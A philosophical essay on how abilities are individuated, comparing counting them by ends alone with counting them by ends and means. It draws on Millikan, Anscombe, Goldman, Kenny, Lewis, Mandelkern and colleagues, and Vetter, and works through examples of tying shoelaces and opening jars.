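# Are abilities identified by what they achieve, or also by how they achieve it?

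## What does it mean to say that two abilities are the same?

An ability is a standing power to do something, such as walk, speak French or tie a shoelace. People also compare abilities, as when they say that two children can both swim or that two pianists can both play the same sonata. Philosophers of action and of mind have not agreed on what makes one person's ability the same as another's. Much of the difficulty is that people often reach the same result in different ways.

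Ruth Garrett Millikan (2000) illustrates the difficulty with a simple example in *On Clear and Confused Ideas*. Two people tie their shoes. One person makes a loop in one lace, wraps the other lace around it and pulls that lace through. The other person makes a loop in each lace and ties the two loops together. The bows are exactly alike. Are the two people exercising the same ability?

Millikan's reply is that "same ability" is ambiguous. Sometimes speakers mean whatever accomplishes the same thing, and then both people have one ability, the ability to tie their shoes. At other times they mean whatever accomplishes the same thing by the same means, and then the abilities are not quite the same. (She raises the matter because she takes concepts to be abilities, so that "same concept" inherits the ambiguity.) Her two readings can stand as two rules:

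- Ends-only criterion: two abilities are the same if and only if they achieve the same end.
- Ends-and-means criterion: two abilities are the same if and only if they achieve the same end by the same means.

The ends-and-means criterion adds a condition to the ends-only criterion, so it can separate abilities that the ends-only criterion treats as the same, but never the reverse. The two shoe-tiers have the same ability under the ends-only criterion and different abilities under the ends-and-means criterion. A third person who has learned both methods has one ability under the ends-only criterion and two under the other, though no one could tell from the finished bows alone that this person knew both methods.

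Whether we identify abilities by their results alone or also by the method used affects what we can infer from one success to another. Suppose two people tie their laces by different methods. Seeing one of them cope with wet laces is some evidence about the other if they share an ability, but may be no evidence if they don't. It also affects whom we credit with an ability. A teacher who is testing the two-loop method will not pass a child who ties a perfect bow another way.

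Neither rule is a way to count a person's abilities. Millikan thought that the idea of counting them "often is not really coherent", and compared abilities to patches of ground, which people can point out and tell apart without a rule for counting them. Will Small (2017), in *Agency and Practical Abilities*, quotes the remark and suspects that she may be right. But once someone has picked out two abilities, we can use either rule to decide whether to call them the same.

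### Ability, end, means and realiser

An ability, in the broad sense, is a power to do something, and an agent or system can have it without using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares abilities to fragility in this respect. A glass is fragile before it breaks, and a person has the ability to raise her arm while it hangs at her side. The entry uses the word more narrowly, only for agents' powers to act, so it counts the power to speak French as an ability but not the power to understand it. This restriction makes little difference to the shoelace problem, which arises for anything that can reach one result in more than one way.

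Having an ability takes more than succeeding once. Someone who hits the bullseye with the first dart she ever throws probably lacks the ability to hit bullseyes, as Hornsby observes in *Knowledge and Abilities in Action*. Anthony Kenny, whom Small discusses, could never remember whether "seize" was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e". He guessed, got it right half the time, and concluded that he could not spell the word. How often a person must succeed depends on the task. Small points out that a basketball player who makes 40 per cent of her three-point shots is outstanding, while one who makes 60 per cent of her free throws is dreadful. In a weaker sense of "able", though, anyone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll it. Alfred Mele calls this simple ability. He contrasts it with intentional ability, which requires some control over the outcome and is the kind the shoe-tiers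 have.

Kenny allowed one exception, holding that a single performance proves the ability if the feat is hard enough. His example was a man who pushes his wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope over Niagara Falls. Small is not persuaded, because we can easily imagine the man getting across by luck. But he says the crossing may well establish that the man can walk a tightrope and handle a wheelbarrow. So a success that is too lucky to prove that someone can achieve a goal may still be good evidence of the abilities they used in the attempt.

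Abilities can also be general or specific. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. The same player has only the general ability when miles from any court and without a racquet. The two criteria mainly concern general abilities, but means can also matter to specific ones. Suppose two people tie their shoelaces by different methods, one of them the two-loop method. On the ends-only criterion, they have the same general ability. But if each had a splint on one thumb, it might rule out the two-loop method and not the other, and then only one of them could tie their laces.

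The end of an ability is the result by which an exercise of it counts as a success. Tying a shoe also wears the lace, but that isn't part of the end, because someone who ties a shoe without wearing the lace has still succeeded. The right end is often harder to identify. Small considers a runner, Amy, who can run a mile in five minutes. She may have an ability to run five-minute miles, or she may have an ability to run, with the time telling us how good it is. Similarly, someone who says that Amy can read *Emma* is normally using Jane Austen's novel to indicate how good her English is, whether or not she has ever opened the book. Millikan asks more generally, in *The Nature of Abilities*, what determines what a learned ability is an ability to do. Both criteria presuppose an answer to this question without supplying one.

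Means are the steps the agent or system takes to reach the end. A realiser is the physical or computational mechanism that underlies an ability, whether or not the agent uses it knowingly. The two are easy to confuse because "how" can refer to either.

A woman might tie her shoes by the wrapping method on weekdays and by the two-loop method on Sundays. Her means change, but her nervous system hardly does, since the different finger movements require different nerve signals but use the same brain, nerves and muscles. Two other people might both use the wrapping method, making the same loop at the same point and pulling the same lace through, although one of them had to relearn it after a stroke and now relies on other regions of the brain. Their means are the same, but the realisers (the parts of the body that carry out the method) differ, a possibility that philosophers call multiple realisability.

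Speech shows how little an agent may know about how she does something. Hornsby notes that most people have almost no idea how they move the parts of their vocal apparatus, and very few English speakers are aware that the "s" in "dogs" and the "s" in "cats" are different sounds, though they produce both correctly. A speaker may choose her words in order to calm somebody down, but she does not choose positions of the tongue in order to produce the words.

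In 1973, Don Locke proposed roughly that abilities be identified by the features of the agent's constitution that account for his success, rather than by the means he uses. Small offers a counterexample in which Sam, who could not cook at all, learns to make spaghetti bolognese and so learns at once to cook spaghetti and to cook the sauce. The same features of Sam seem to account for both successes, yet cooking spaghetti and cooking the sauce are two abilities. A defender of Locke could answer that a closer look at Sam would reveal different features for the pasta and for the sauce. That may be so, but anyone who looks for those features has already decided, on some basis other than inspecting Sam, that there are two abilities.

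### Doing one thing by doing another

In English, the word "by" links an end to its means. A person opens a door by turning the key, and turns the key by moving their hand. Philosophers of action have argued for decades about what "by" connects.

The standard example comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man moves his arm up and down, thereby working a pump, thereby refilling the water supply of a house, thereby poisoning the people who live there. Anscombe asked whether there are as many actions here as there are descriptions. According to Speaks's (2004) *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, she answered that when a person does one thing by doing another, there is one action under several descriptions. Donald Davidson agreed, but Alvin Goldman disagreed in *A Theory of Human Action*. In Loebner's (2018) summary, Goldman held that an agent may do several distinct things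 in one, and so produces that many separate acts. Goldman called the relation between these acts level-generation. For example, turning the key level-generates opening the door. This relation is not quite causation. Turning the key causes the bolt to slide, but it would be odd to say that it causes the agent's opening of the door. *Act individuation and basic acts* makes the same point about flipping a switch and turning on a light.

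The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* lists problems for each side. If every difference of description makes a different act, then the man who pumps at noon while smiling has done three pumpings. If moving his hands is the same act as the poisoning, then, since he moved his hands before he poisoned anyone, he moved his hands before he moved his hands. One reply from Anscombe's side is that the second result is merely odd, as it is odd but true that a man married his widow.

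Deciding how to count actions does little to settle how to count abilities. Even if Anscombe is right that turning the key and opening the door are a single action on a particular occasion, the ability to turn keys and the ability to open this door are different, because someone who can turn keys may be too weak to open the door when it sticks. Using capacities to count actions does not help much either. David Charles has argued that Aristotle would count actions by the capacities they exercise. On this view, moving one's hands and moving them quickly are one action because they exercise a single capacity, while poisoning is another action. The encyclopedia's entry objects that this requires a way to count capacities that does not depend on counting actions.

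The structure does carry over. Hornsby separates two patterns that "by" can cover. In the first, a person does one thing by doing a second, and the second by doing a third, as with the key. In the second, she does one thing by doing several, none of which is done by doing the next. For example, one makes an omelette by finding a bowl, breaking the eggs and whisking them. Tying shoelaces mostly follows the second pattern. The loop, the wrap and the pull are components of tying the bow, and each is done through a short chain of other actions. Comparing two people's means therefore involves comparing their lists of steps and the order of those steps.

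Annette Baier (1972), in *Ways and Means*, approached the same structure out of dissatisfaction with Goldman, who, like Arthur Danto before him, put bodily movements at the bottom of the chain. Baier looked instead to competences, which are simple skilled activities like digging, stirring and walking. Her argument rests on a difference between two sorts of description. "He got his feet wet" implies that he did so in some way, perhaps by wading, washing them or using a hose, but leaves open which. "He waded" names the way and need not imply any further result. "Tying one's shoes" seems to behave like "getting one's feet wet", since it names an outcome and leaves the method open. This may be why the ends-only reading comes so naturally in Millikan's example. It would not come so naturally with "swimming", because a person who crosses the river in a boat reaches the far bank without swimming.

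The ends-and-means criterion can apply to tying one's shoes even though some philosophers have called this a basic action, one that a person does without doing it by doing anything else. If it were basic in that sense, the criterion would have no means to compare. But "basic" has more than one sense. A baseball pitcher may know of no simpler action by which to pitch, and may be unable to move his hands in just that way except when throwing, but he still pitches by moving his hands. Similarly, a practised adult may have forgotten that tying her laces involves steps, but she still makes the bow by first making a loop.

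But something is a means or an end only in relation to something else. For an adult in a hurry, the loop is a means to the bow. For a five-year-old learning to make loops, the loop is the end, and pinching the lace between finger and thumb is the means. In Anscombe's example, the pumping is the end of the arm movement and a means to the poisoning. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, reports her view that repeatedly asking the man "Why?" brings out his descriptions of what he is doing in the reverse of the order in which he reasons from end to means. Both orders contain the same items, and each item between the first and the last is an end in relation to one neighbour and a means in relation to the other.

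So a difference in means at one level is a difference in ends at the level below. By the ends-only criterion, Millikan's two people share the ability to tie a bow, but only one of them has shown an ability to knot two loops together. The two criteria conflict only once someone has specified the end, which need not be the bow. If the end is keeping a shoe on, the bow is itself a means, and by the ends-only criterion a person who fastens a buckle has the same ability as both of them.

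## Why identify an ability by what it achieves alone?

The ends-only criterion ignores how a person reaches a specified end. The idea is much older than Millikan's shoelace example. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that powers, unlike most things, have no colour or shape by which to tell them apart, so he looks only at what a power is set over (what it deals with) and what it does. He counts powers as the same if they deal with the same thing and do the same thing, and as different if they differ in both respects.

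Socrates' rule identifies an ability by what it deals with and what it does. It doesn't mention means, but it differs slightly from the ends-only criterion because he doesn't say how to count abilities that share only one of these features. A shepherd's skill and a butcher's both deal with sheep but do different things to them. They are two abilities by the ends-only criterion, while Socrates' rule leaves the question open. He uses the rule to separate knowledge from opinion. His companion Glaucon agrees that these are different powers, since knowledge is infallible and opinion is not, and Socrates infers that they must deal with different things. That doesn't follow, because different abilities can deal with the same thing, as the shepherd's and the butcher's do. Socrates and Glaucon also treat a difference in reliability as a difference in power. Someone using the ends-only criterion could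 reply that knowledge and opinion have the same end, a true answer, and that knowledge is better at reaching it.

In *On the Soul (de anima)*, Aristotle holds that to say what the power of nutrition, perception or thought is, we must first say what feeding, perceiving or thinking is, and before that study the objects of these activities, such as food. Menn (2002) finds this order of definition already implicit in Aristotle's definition of the soul. This approach fits the ends-only criterion for sight and hearing, because finding out about colours and finding out about sounds are different results. Shape is a harder case, because Aristotle holds that we perceive it by more than one sense and have no special sense for it. Suppose one person learns that a coin is round by looking and another by feeling it. On the ends-only criterion, they share an ability to tell the coin's shape. For Aristotle,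 one has used sight and the other touch, which are two powers even when they give the same result.

### The child, the chemist and the sugar

Millikan's case for counting by ends comes from her theory of concepts. She is concerned with concepts of what she calls substances, which are things about which we can learn something at one meeting that will hold good at the next. Sugar, cats and one's mother are all substances in this sense. A child who finds out that sugar is sweet can use the discovery only if she recognises sugar when she meets it again. So having a concept of sugar is mainly having an ability to reidentify sugar, along with some grasp of what there is to learn about it. (One can ask at what temperature gold melts, but not how tall it is.)

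A child may identify sugar by taste, while an organic chemist has much more reliable tests. Millikan says that they have the same concept, because both can identify sugar, but different *conceptions* of it. Concepts are counted by what they achieve, while counting conceptions also takes into account how they achieve it. A person's conception of a substance consists of her ways of identifying it and her disposition to expect some of its properties, but not others, to stay the same from one encounter to the next. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had a large and normal English vocabulary, but she identified what people were telling her about mostly through touch and vibration. She shared many concepts with people who could see and hear, though her conceptions were quite different from theirs.

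Millikan argues for this division from the fact that every way of recognising something can fail. People recognise family members by face, voice, footsteps, handwriting and clothes, but in some conditions they would fail to recognise even a husband or wife. Nobody has an infallible method for settling who the person is, just as even a good walker has no way of walking that rules out tripping. So no method defines what the concept is a concept of. If one did, certain mistakes would be impossible. Millikan's mother once insisted that her own father was "Uncle Albert", and she would have been right if the name had meant whoever she was disposed to call by it.

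People also change their methods. In *With Enemies Like These, I Don't Need Friends*, Millikan mentions that she no longer recognises her mother by smell. *A common structure for concepts of individuals, stuffs, and real kinds* (1998) makes the same point about a child's word "cat", which remains a word for cats through large changes in how the child identifies them. In *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, Millikan imagines meeting someone new in a crowd. At first you can keep track of him only by following him with your eyes. Meanwhile you memorise his face, or perhaps just his clothes, and can then find him again after losing sight of him. Later you learn his name and some facts about him, and can pick up news of him when he is nowhere near. By the ends-and-means criterion, you have acquired several abilities and may have lost the earliest, whereas by the ends-only criterion you have had one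 ability throughout and it has improved.

According to Millikan, someone who is partway through learning to ride a bicycle has partly learned to cycle, rather than learned something different. She thinks the same may be true of two-year-olds who call lions and tigers "kitty". The linguist George Lakoff took this as a sign that two-year-olds have different categories from adults. Millikan asks how he knows that they don't think lions are housecats grown big. If they do, they have the adult category but are still bad at applying it.

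Most of these examples show that a person's means do not determine her end. A defender of the ends-and-means criterion can accept that, because the criterion only says that means count as well. On that view, the half-trained cyclist has part of an ability to cycle by a particular method. The changing learner is better evidence for Millikan, because the two criteria describe the case differently and the ends-only description is more natural. We would normally say that you got better at recognising the man from the crowd, not that you kept swapping one ability for another.

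Concepts may also be an especially favourable case for her. When the chemist tells the child that yeast feeds on sugar, the child learns something about the stuff she already knows by its taste. That is hard to explain unless they share a concept. We don't seem to need a shared ability to explain anything comparable about two people who tie their laces differently.

### Knowing how to use an extinct program

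Millikan makes the argument about abilities in general in the section "Distinguishing Abilities by Means or Ends" of her book. Suppose you once learned to use the word processor WordPrefab 2.2. For the last fifteen years you have had a stenographer and haven't looked at any newer program, and no copy of the old one survives. Do you still know how to do word processing?

According to Millikan, you know how to do word processing, not just how to do it with WordPrefab 2.2, even though you aren't in a position to do any. Everyone who does word processing uses some program, just as everyone who swims uses some stroke. If we distinguish strokes finely enough, no swimmer has mastered all of them. So if knowing how to do something by one means didn't amount to knowing how to do it, nobody would know how to swim.

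One could reply to this argument that a person knows how to swim if she has at least one of the many abilities whose end is swimming. Ordinary swimmers would then know how to swim, even if each had a slightly different ability. But this reply groups those abilities by their shared end, so anyone who gives it concedes that grouping by ends alone is useful. Millikan claims no more than that in this passage. She says there is nothing wrong with distinguishing abilities by means for some purposes, but warns that if we do it finely enough, two people may rarely, if ever, have exactly the same ability.

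Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, attribute to Millikan the stronger view that we shouldn't count abilities by their means, because there is no principled way to separate one means of identifying a substance from another. Millikan does ask how many ways you can identify your best friend by looking, and finds no clear principle for counting them. But this is a weak reason for leaving means out, since she thinks we can tell abilities apart without being able to count them, and the same could be true of means. The two ways of tying a shoelace, for example, are easy to tell apart, even if ways of recognising a friend are not.

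Millikan's discussion of means that become part of the end is more useful. She contrasts rowing straight when there happens to be a crosswind with setting out to row straight in a crosswind. If the wind drops, the first rower still succeeds, but the second has not done what she set out to do. The rowers have different ends, so they have different abilities even by the ends-only criterion, though a spectator on a windy day might see no difference between them. Someone walking on a mountain trail, by contrast, constantly adjusts her steps to the ground without aiming at any particular adjustment, so her adjustments are only means.

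The ends-only criterion can recognise an ability to swim butterfly, or to tie a shoe by the two-loop method, when the person is trying to swim or tie it that way. A child who only wants her shoe tied, and happens to use two loops, is exercising the ability to tie her shoe. A teacher who insists on the two-loop method is testing for a different end, which is tying the shoe by that method.

### What decides which end an ability has?

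Millikan argues that a person's dispositions cannot settle what an ability's end is. Everyone who stands on a carpet is disposed to flatten it, but that is not an ability. People can also have an ability while being disposed to fail. She imagines a chef who knows how to make dodo stew but hasn't heard that the last dodo has died. Pedlars are passing off other meat as dodo, so he would very probably fail if he tried to make the stew, but he hasn't forgotten how.

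Being disposed to succeed is not enough for having an ability either. In Millikan's example, a cat named Macaffee has learned to get people to let him in by stretching up and scratching at the window beside the door, where they can see and hear him. New owners who dislike cats move in and install an automatic door for someone in a wheelchair. Its push button happens to be exactly where Macaffee scratches. On the first day, he will get the door open if he tries, but Millikan says he does not yet know how to let himself in, because he would succeed by pure chance.

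Millikan's own answer is historical. She holds that an innate ability is an ability to do whatever natural selection selected the underlying mechanism for doing. In her example, a frog snaps up a pellet, but that doesn't make the pellet its prey, because the reflex evolved to catch something else.

Learned abilities, such as recognising gasoline, need another step because natural selection didn't give them to us directly. It gave people mechanisms for learning, which adjust themselves to new tasks. A learned ability is an ability to do what such a mechanism has adjusted itself to do, provided that it adjusted in the way that made it useful to our ancestors. Papineau and Shea illustrate this with faces. Your ancestors benefited from learning faces, and when the mechanism they passed on to you works in the same way on a face they never saw, you acquire an ability to recognise that face. The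 learning history can be very short. In one of Millikan's examples, a child sees that stirring red strawberries into vanilla ice cream turns it pink, and from then on she knows how to make pink ice cream.

But history alone does not give anyone an ability. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* points out that a device can have a function it cannot perform. To have an ability, a person also needs an intact mechanism and a disposition to succeed in the conditions that accounted for her past successes. A swimmer who would now sink in the calm lake where she learned to swim has lost the ability.

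Those conditions vary from person to person because people learn by different means. Millikan therefore denies that there is any one set of conditions in which everyone who has the ability to swim must be able to swim. This is a drawback of identifying abilities by what they achieve, because to predict when somebody will succeed, we still have to know what means she uses.

The appeal to history also has stranger consequences. Suppose some molecules came together by chance a minute ago to form an exact duplicate of a trained swimmer. The duplicate has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on this account it lacks the ability to swim, even if it crosses the pool easily. Practice wouldn't help, because natural selection never selected the mechanisms it would practise with. Millikan says she isn't interested in trading counterexamples from odd possible worlds, or in how we ordinarily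 use the word "ability". She also invites readers who dislike her account of normal function to substitute their own. So we can keep the ends-only criterion without the evolutionary story, as long as something other than a person's current dispositions determines what her ability is for.

A more ordinary difficulty is that the history may fit several ends equally well. Every time a child succeeded in tying a bow, she also kept her shoe on, so the history doesn't settle which of these she learned to do. Appealing to what she was trying to do doesn't settle it either, because for Millikan, trying to do something, in the sense that matters here, is running a mechanism designed to do it, and what the mechanism was designed to do depends on the same history. Millikan does accept that some questions of this kind have no answer. If you have mixed up two people and filed what you learned about both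 under one name, there may be no answer to the question of which person your concept is a concept of. That seems right for confused concepts, but the child learning to tie a bow isn't confused about anything.

### One man under two names

The other objection is that we may need means to describe what a person doesn't know. Archie Leach was the original name of the film star Cary Grant, so anyone who recognises Grant recognises Leach. But a person can believe that Cary Grant was a film star without believing that Archie Leach was. Followers of Gottlob Frege explain this by saying that she thinks of one man under two modes of presentation, and that her concepts differ because the modes do. Michael Dummett suggested that a mode of presentation is a procedure for arriving at the thing one is thinking of, which makes it a kind of means. If we identify concepts only by what they pick out, it is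 not obvious how to describe her ignorance.

Millikan would say that this person has two concepts of one man and doesn't know it. This is compatible with the ends-only criterion. By that criterion, an ability to identify Grant and an ability to identify Leach are the same ability, but one person can have the same ability twice, just as a house can have two thermostats that do the same job. They count as two because she has not connected them. Millikan borrows a picture from P. F. Strawson and Michael Lockwood, in which the hearer keeps two mental files on the man and the sentence "Cary Grant is Archie Leach" leads her to merge them.

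As Papineau and Shea present Millikan's view, when we explain what people do, we normally assume that they have recognised who is who. When they haven't, we mention whichever part of their conception matters in that case, such as a name by which they recognise someone. Papineau and Shea doubt that we always work case by case. If you hear that Jim doesn't know that Cary Grant is Archie Leach, you understand at once, even if you know nothing else about how Jim sees the world. "Cary Grant" goes with a widely shared conception of a film star in Los Angeles, and "Archie Leach" with one of a poor boy from Bristol who performed in a circus. They don't think this refutes Millikan, because many people can share a conception of someone without that conception determining whom they are thinking about.

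Papineau and Shea find it harder to see how Millikan can explain doubt. If accepting that Cary Grant is Archie Leach merges the two files, then someone who accepted it years ago no longer has a separate file on Leach. Suppose this person glimpses a magazine over somebody's shoulder and begins to wonder whether it was Clark Gable who was Archie Leach. She seems to have no concept of Leach left with which to wonder this. Millikan answers that the doubter has to reconstruct the lost file by guessing which information belonged in it. Papineau and Shea reply that people often doubt such things without reconstructing anything, as when a witness asks himself whether Jim really was the man he saw robbing the grocery store.

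Papineau and Shea offer Millikan several possible replies. The witness may be thinking of the robber through a description, "the man who robbed the grocery store", rather than through a second concept of Jim. Perhaps people seldom believe an identity completely, and so seldom merge the files completely. Some concepts may be in formats that the mind can't merge, such as the look of a circle and its definition as the points at a given distance from a centre. Or the doubter may be thinking about her own concepts, aware that other people have two where she has one. Papineau and Shea think Millikan could adopt any of these replies and keep her central claim that conceptions don't determine what a concept refers to, though the one about incomplete belief would make merging files rarer and less interesting.

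Even with these repairs, we need to know how people do something to explain their behaviour. Someone who has seen a man's films and a childhood friend of his may both be able to recognise him, and on the ends-only criterion they have the same ability. But only the friend is likely to pick him out in an old school photograph.

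## Do theories of ability leave room for means?

Millikan asked what determines which end an ability has. Most other philosophers who write about ability ask what makes it true that someone can do something. They answer that a person has the ability to do A if and only if some condition holds. An answer of this form doesn't settle whether two people have the same ability, but it does show which facts about a person matter to whether she has it, and so whether her means are among them.

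### Succeeding if you try

The best-known formula is the conditional analysis, which goes back to David Hume and G. E. Moore: S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried. It includes an attempt and a result but no means. On this analysis, Millikan's shoe-tiers can both tie their shoes as long as each would end up with a tied shoe if they tried, however they move their fingers.

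Means still affect whether the condition holds, because S has to try in some way. Suppose a woman knows both the wrapping method and the two-loop method but always wraps, and a splint on her thumb now makes wrapping impossible. If she tried to tie her shoe, she would start wrapping out of habit and fail. On the conditional analysis, she can't tie her shoe, even though she would succeed if she made two loops.

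Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, describe a lift with a similar problem. Someone has crossed the wires of its two buttons, so "1" takes John to the basement and "B" takes him to the ground floor. John doesn't know this. If he tried to avoid the ground floor, he would press "B" and end up on the ground floor, so the conditional analysis implies that he can't avoid it. By the same reasoning, he can't avoid the basement. But whichever button he presses, he will avoid one of them. The analysis goes wrong because it considers only the means John would choose for each goal.

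Two older objections concern the attempt. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with a pathological aversion to red sweets. He would take one if he chose to, but his aversion leaves him unable to touch one. J. L. Austin described a good golfer who misses an easy putt. He tried and missed, so it is false that he would have holed it if he had tried, but we still think he had the ability.

Michael Fara and Kadri Vihvelin responded by treating abilities as dispositions, which can fail to show when something interferes, as when padding keeps a fragile glass from breaking. For Fara, S has the ability to do A in certain circumstances if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to in those circumstances. This still doesn't mention means. Vihvelin's version requires S to have some intrinsic property (a feature of her own make-up, such as the condition of her nerves and muscles) that would, together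 with her trying, cause her to do A. This property realises the ability but is not a means of doing A, and any suitable realiser will do.

Vetter objects in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that people often exercise abilities without trying to. A cyclist who almost loses her balance on a wet road stays on the bicycle partly by means of a series of movements she has no time to choose or intend. An account that ties every exercise of an ability to an attempt therefore fits people's goals better than the steps they take to reach them.

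### Some means or other

On Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan's own account, S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action such that S would do A if she tried to do that action. The action need not be A itself. The woman with the splint can tie her shoe because she would tie it if she tried to make two loops. A healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes because he would do so if he tried to do something else, such as work on a paper, even though he would breathe abnormally if he concentrated on breathing normally.

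An action is practically available, roughly, if S could reasonably settle on it in deciding whether to do A, which requires her to know how it bears on A. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but she doesn't know that the seventh is the winner. To show that there is a sense in which she isn't able to win, they put her in a falling plane where one button turns on the autopilot and the other ninety-nine ignite the fuel. If the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot and Lizzie replied "I can!", they could rightly hold it against her. But in the prize case, a bystander who knows about the seventh button can truly say that Lizzie is able to win, since she just has to press it. Mandelkern and colleagues conclude that "able" has a subjective reading, which depends on what the agent knows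 about her situation, and an objective one, which depends on all the relevant facts. On the subjective reading, Lizzie must be able to carry out the means and also know that it is a means to this end.

David Lewis left a similar analysis among his papers when he died in 2001. According to his *Outline of “Nihil Obstat”*, you are able to do something if and only if there is some basic action such that doing it would be doing that thing, and there is no obstacle to your doing it. An obstacle is something that would cause you not to act and, Lewis adds, would still be there if things were slightly different. Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle call this a "robust preventer" in their commentary, *Nihil Obstat*.

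Lewis was undecided about whether being able to do something requires knowing which basic action would achieve the result. We sometimes say that a person who doesn't know a lock's combination can't open it. But Lewis noted that the secrets behind the lock would be even safer if it were also on a timer, so that she was "unable to open" it as well as ignorant of the combination. This suggests that, without the timer, she could in a sense have opened it. *Nihil Obstat* (Kirschbaum 2025) develops Lewis's outline into an account of the rule of thumb people use to ascribe abilities. That account too requires only that a suitable basic action exist.

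Both Lewis's formula and that of Mandelkern and colleagues include a means, but only as an unspecified "some action". Each shoe-tier can do something that would result in a tied shoe, so the same statement is true of both, which fits the ends-only criterion. If we replace "some action" with a particular method, the statement is true of only one of them, as the ends-and-means criterion requires. Someone who accepts either formula can therefore still choose between the criteria.

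A defender of means might claim some support from the notion of practical availability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this is itself a notion of ability, which Mandelkern and colleagues don't try to reduce to anything else. Taking a red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man, and the natural explanation is that they can do it and he can't. If so, nobody is able to tie a shoe without being able to carry out some method of tying it. But it doesn't follow that people who carry out different methods have different abilities, since the formula doesn't require any particular method.

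### Counting only successes

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) rejects both the conditional analysis and the idea that ability is a kind of possibility. A simplified version of her "success view" is that S has the ability to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which S intends to do A. This proportion includes successes by every method.

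Sometimes a very low proportion of successes has to be enough for an ability. Vetter and Jaster (2017) note in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. An innovative artist may produce an innovative work only once or twice in a lifetime.

Barbara Vetter's account of abilities as potentialities leaves out even the attempt. Philosophers usually identify a disposition by a trigger and a response; fragility, for example, is a disposition to break when struck. Potentialities, on Vetter's account, have no trigger and are identified by their manifestation alone, which is what they are potentialities to do. An ability is therefore an ability to tie a shoe simply because its exercise is tying a shoe. Means can enter only as part of the manifestation, as in a potentiality to tie a shoe by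 the two-loop method, much as the ends-only criterion admits them only as part of the end.

### Three ways to open a jar

If having an ability requires having some means, we might think being able to reach an end is just being able to reach it by one means or another. Whether this claim is true depends on how we read it.

Suppose Rosa has three ways of opening a tight jar: running hot water over the lid, tapping its edge and levering it with a spoon. Each works 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If one fails, she tries the next. All three fail 0.4³ = 6.4 per cent of the time, so she opens the jar 93.6 per cent of the time.

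Now suppose that, in this context, having an ability requires success in at least 90 per cent of attempts. On the success view, Rosa has the ability to open jars, but she lacks the ability to open them with hot water, the ability to open them by tapping and the ability to open them with a spoon.

Anthony Kenny described a case with the same structure. Given a pack of cards, he could pick out on request a card that was either red or black, but he could not pick out a red card on request, or a black one. Drawing from a full pack, he would get the requested colour half the time and a red or black card every time.

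Kenny used the case to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility. Suppose that being able to do something just meant doing it in at least one possible situation of the right sort. If Kenny can pick a red or black card, then he picks one in some such situation, and that card is either red or black. So he would be able to pick a red card or able to pick a black one, but he thought he had neither ability. The same argument applies to Rosa's jars. Whenever she opens a jar, she does so by one of her methods. If one possible success were enough, she couldn't have the ability to open jars without also having the ability to open them by a particular method. The success view avoids this because the successes that bring her up to 90 per cent can come from different methods.

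The cases differ in two ways. Red and black are different results, while Rosa's alternatives are routes to the same result. Rosa also decides which route to take, though she can't rely on any of them, while Kenny can't do anything to favour either colour.

Mandelkern and colleagues answer Kenny differently for single occasions and for general abilities. They accept that if Leo can draw a red or a black card right now, then he can draw a red card now or he can draw a black card now, though there may be no fact about which. They reject this inference for general abilities. On their account, S can generally do A if, in a suitable proportion of normal situations, some available action would result in A if she tried it. The action may differ from one situation to the next, so hot water might open Monday's jar and the spoon might open Tuesday's. It would be a stronger claim that the same action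 would work in enough normal situations, and none of Rosa's three methods would.

Someone might reply that trying each method in turn is itself a means. Rosa can use hot water, then tap, then lever, stopping when the lid moves, and this procedure works 93.6 per cent of the time. So she does have the ability by a single means.

The reply is correct. To use the procedure, Rosa has to notice when a method has failed, and the failure has to leave the jar fit for another attempt. None of the three methods requires either condition on its own. A bomb-disposal expert with three methods that each work 60 per cent of the time can't expect to succeed 93.6 per cent of the time, because a failure may set off the bomb before she can try another method.

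But if procedures count as means, the ends-and-means criterion becomes much stricter. Someone who starts with the spoon and ends with the hot water follows a different procedure from Rosa, so by that criterion they have a different ability, even though they know the same three methods and open just as many jars. We could avoid this by ignoring the order, but then we need a rule for which differences between procedures count as differences in means.

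The calculation also depends on the methods being independent. A lid that hot water won't loosen is probably very tight, so tapping may not loosen it either. If all three methods worked on exactly the same jars, Rosa would open only 60 per cent of her jars, no more than she would with one method. The methods also have to be alternatives. If heating, tapping and levering were three steps of one method, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, she would open only 0.6³, or 21.6 per cent, of her jars.

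### When one means is blocked

Ben has only one way of opening jars, a rubber strap that grips the lid, but it works 94 per cent of the time. Out of a thousand jars, we would expect Rosa to open 936 and Ben 940. Chance alone would usually produce a bigger difference than that, so their results give us almost no reason to think they differ.

If Rosa loses her hot water and Ben loses his strap, Rosa still has two methods and opens 1 − 0.4², or 84 per cent, of her jars, while Ben opens none. Their success was almost equal before the change, but Rosa's was more robust, meaning that more of it survives a change in circumstances. A 90 per cent threshold doesn't show this difference either, because both now fall below it.

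A defender of the success view can distinguish Rosa from Ben without mentioning means, by widening the range of relevant situations. Suppose that one of the agent's methods is blocked in a tenth of those situations. Rosa then succeeds in 92.6 per cent of them (nine tenths of 93.6 plus one tenth of 84) and Ben in 84.6 per cent. With the threshold at 90 per cent, Rosa has the ability and Ben doesn't. Rosa would still pass, at 90.3 per cent, if each of her three methods were independently blocked a tenth of the time, which allows for her having more methods that could be blocked than Ben, who has one.

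So the success view can account for the difference between Rosa and Ben without mentioning means in its formula. But we need to know their means to see that a missing strap is a situation worth including. Ben might also deny that this situation is relevant. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, cites John Greco's remark that being unable to hit fastballs in the dark or with sand in his eyes doesn't count against someone's ability to hit them. Ben could say the same about opening jars without his strap.

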